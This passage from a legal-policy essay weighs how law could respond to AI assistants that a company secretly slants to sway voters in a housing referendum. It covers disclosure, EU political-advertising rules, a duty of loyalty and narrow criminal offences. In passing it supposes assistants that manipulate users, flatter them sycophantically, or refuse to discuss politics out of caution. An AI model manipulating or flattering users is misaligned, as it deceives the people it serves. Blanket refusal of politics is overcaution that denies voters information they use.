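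Disclosure can also make the person who discloses behave worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. With an AI system, the risk comes from the company rather than the model, because the company could set a stronger slant once it had given the required notice.

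The existing rule that comes closest to covering manipulation for political aims is the EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label, name their sponsor and identify the vote they concern. The definition includes messages designed to influence a referendum, even a local one, and covers material that an organisation produces in-house. If the city were in the EU, an authority could argue that each slanted answer about housing was an unlabelled political advertisement. The company would reply that its assistant answers questions and does not distribute messages. No court has settled the point. This is still the strongest claim against the company under any rule now in force, because the authority would not have to show harm, a purchase or that anyone changed sides.

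The regulation also shows how a disclosure law can chill speech. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in October 2025, and both blamed the new rules, which include strict limits on targeting. That hurts small campaigns most, since they have fewer other ways to reach voters. AI companies might similarly make their assistants refuse to discuss politics, and many voters would lose a source of information they use. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. If a disclosure rule applied only when a company had deliberately made its assistant favor one side, ordinary assistants could answer without a notice.

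### A duty of loyalty

An investment adviser in the United States must put clients' interests first and disclose any conflict of interest. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), an adviser bought shares, recommended them to clients and sold them when the price rose. The Supreme Court held that regulators could require the adviser to disclose this practice without proving that it intended to harm its clients or that any of them had lost money. The clients were entitled to know whose interests the advice served. A voter who asked an AI assistant about housing could similarly complain of not being told whose interests its answer served.

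The Digital Fairness Act applies this idea to software that makes purchases. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), if a shopping agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose it and ask the customer to confirm. The agent must do so even when the customer has told it to buy without asking. The rule would not cover political advice, but a legislature could extend it to any assistant whose provider has a hidden stake in what users decide.

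Since 2018, US Senator Brian Schatz has proposed a broader duty in the Data Care Act, which Congress has not passed. It would forbid online services from using people's data against them in a way that causes material harm or that a reasonable user would find unexpected and highly offensive. The second condition doesn't require financial loss, so it might cover a service that uses what a voter has said about herself to steer her. A company that gave every user the same slanted answer would not breach the duty, because it would not be using anyone's data.

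It is hard to decide what loyalty requires. If it means doing what the user wants, an assistant that always agreed with the woman who quarrelled with her sister would be loyal. If it means serving her real interests, a court would have to decide what those are, which is even harder when the question is how she should vote. A narrower duty, limited to hidden conflicts of interest, would avoid both problems but would not address sycophancy.

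The law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a platform that earns money from its users' attention cannot be loyal to them, because its directors must also serve shareholders. Law firms and private hospitals face a similar tension and still owe duties to clients and patients. But the conflict may be worse for a free assistant, whose users don't pay for advice as a lawyer's clients do. Calling such a company loyal could also make users trust it more than they should.

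Free speech law limits this design as well. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of general investment newsletters was not an adviser under the federal statute, because he did not tailor his advice to individual clients. A chat assistant answers each user separately, so it resembles an adviser more than a newspaper does. An honest campaign chatbot would owe no such duty, because its users know it works for one side.

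The usual sanction would also need to change. A disloyal adviser normally has to hand over his profits, but the company in the referendum case gained votes. Unless a developer paid it to support the proposal, there would be no profit to recover, so a regulator would need the power to impose a fine.

### A narrow criminal offence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 2023 that making "counterfeit people" should be a crime, as counterfeiting money is, because both destroy trust that everyone relies on. Şimşek thinks a general offence of this kind would be hard to justify, since it would also cover satire, parody and fiction. Şimşek considers an offence more defensible if it applies only to people who use such counterfeits with intent to defraud, manipulate public opinion, interfere with democratic processes or exploit the vulnerable. Even then, the law would need to define "manipulate public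 opinion" so that it doesn't cover most political campaigns.

Britain has an offence that comes close to covering the referendum case. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to make a misrepresentation with the intention of interfering in how people take part in politics, if the conduct is carried out for a foreign power or is meant to benefit one. A misrepresentation can concern a person's purpose, and can consist of true information presented misleadingly. If a foreign government had paid the company to steer the voters, a prosecutor would have a plausible case without showing that anyone had lost money or changed sides. The offence would not apply if the company acted for itself or for a local property developer.

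The requirement of a foreign power keeps the offence out of ordinary domestic politics, but a domestic sponsor who deceived voters in the same way would wrong them just as much. Removing the requirement would put every campaigner at risk of prosecution for presenting true facts selectively. A legislature could replace it with the covert-aim definition and require proof that a senior person knew of the instruction and hid it.

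Mondaq's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) describes an early Tennessee bill without such limits. It would have made it a felony, with 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or to simulate human emotional relationships. Encouraging suicide is dangerous, but many companion apps that adults choose to use simulate emotional relationships. A developer facing such a sentence would probably withdraw the app, including from lonely people it helped.

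Criminal law is also the most powerful tool a governing party has against its opponents, since an investigation can damage a company during a campaign even if it ends in acquittal. The law could reduce that danger by requiring an independent prosecutor's approval and forbidding charges based only on an assistant's answers. Prosecutors would then have to find the instruction to slant those answers. A company with no duty to keep its prompts could delete the instruction after the vote, leaving the prosecutor with the conversations but no proof of who decided to slant them.
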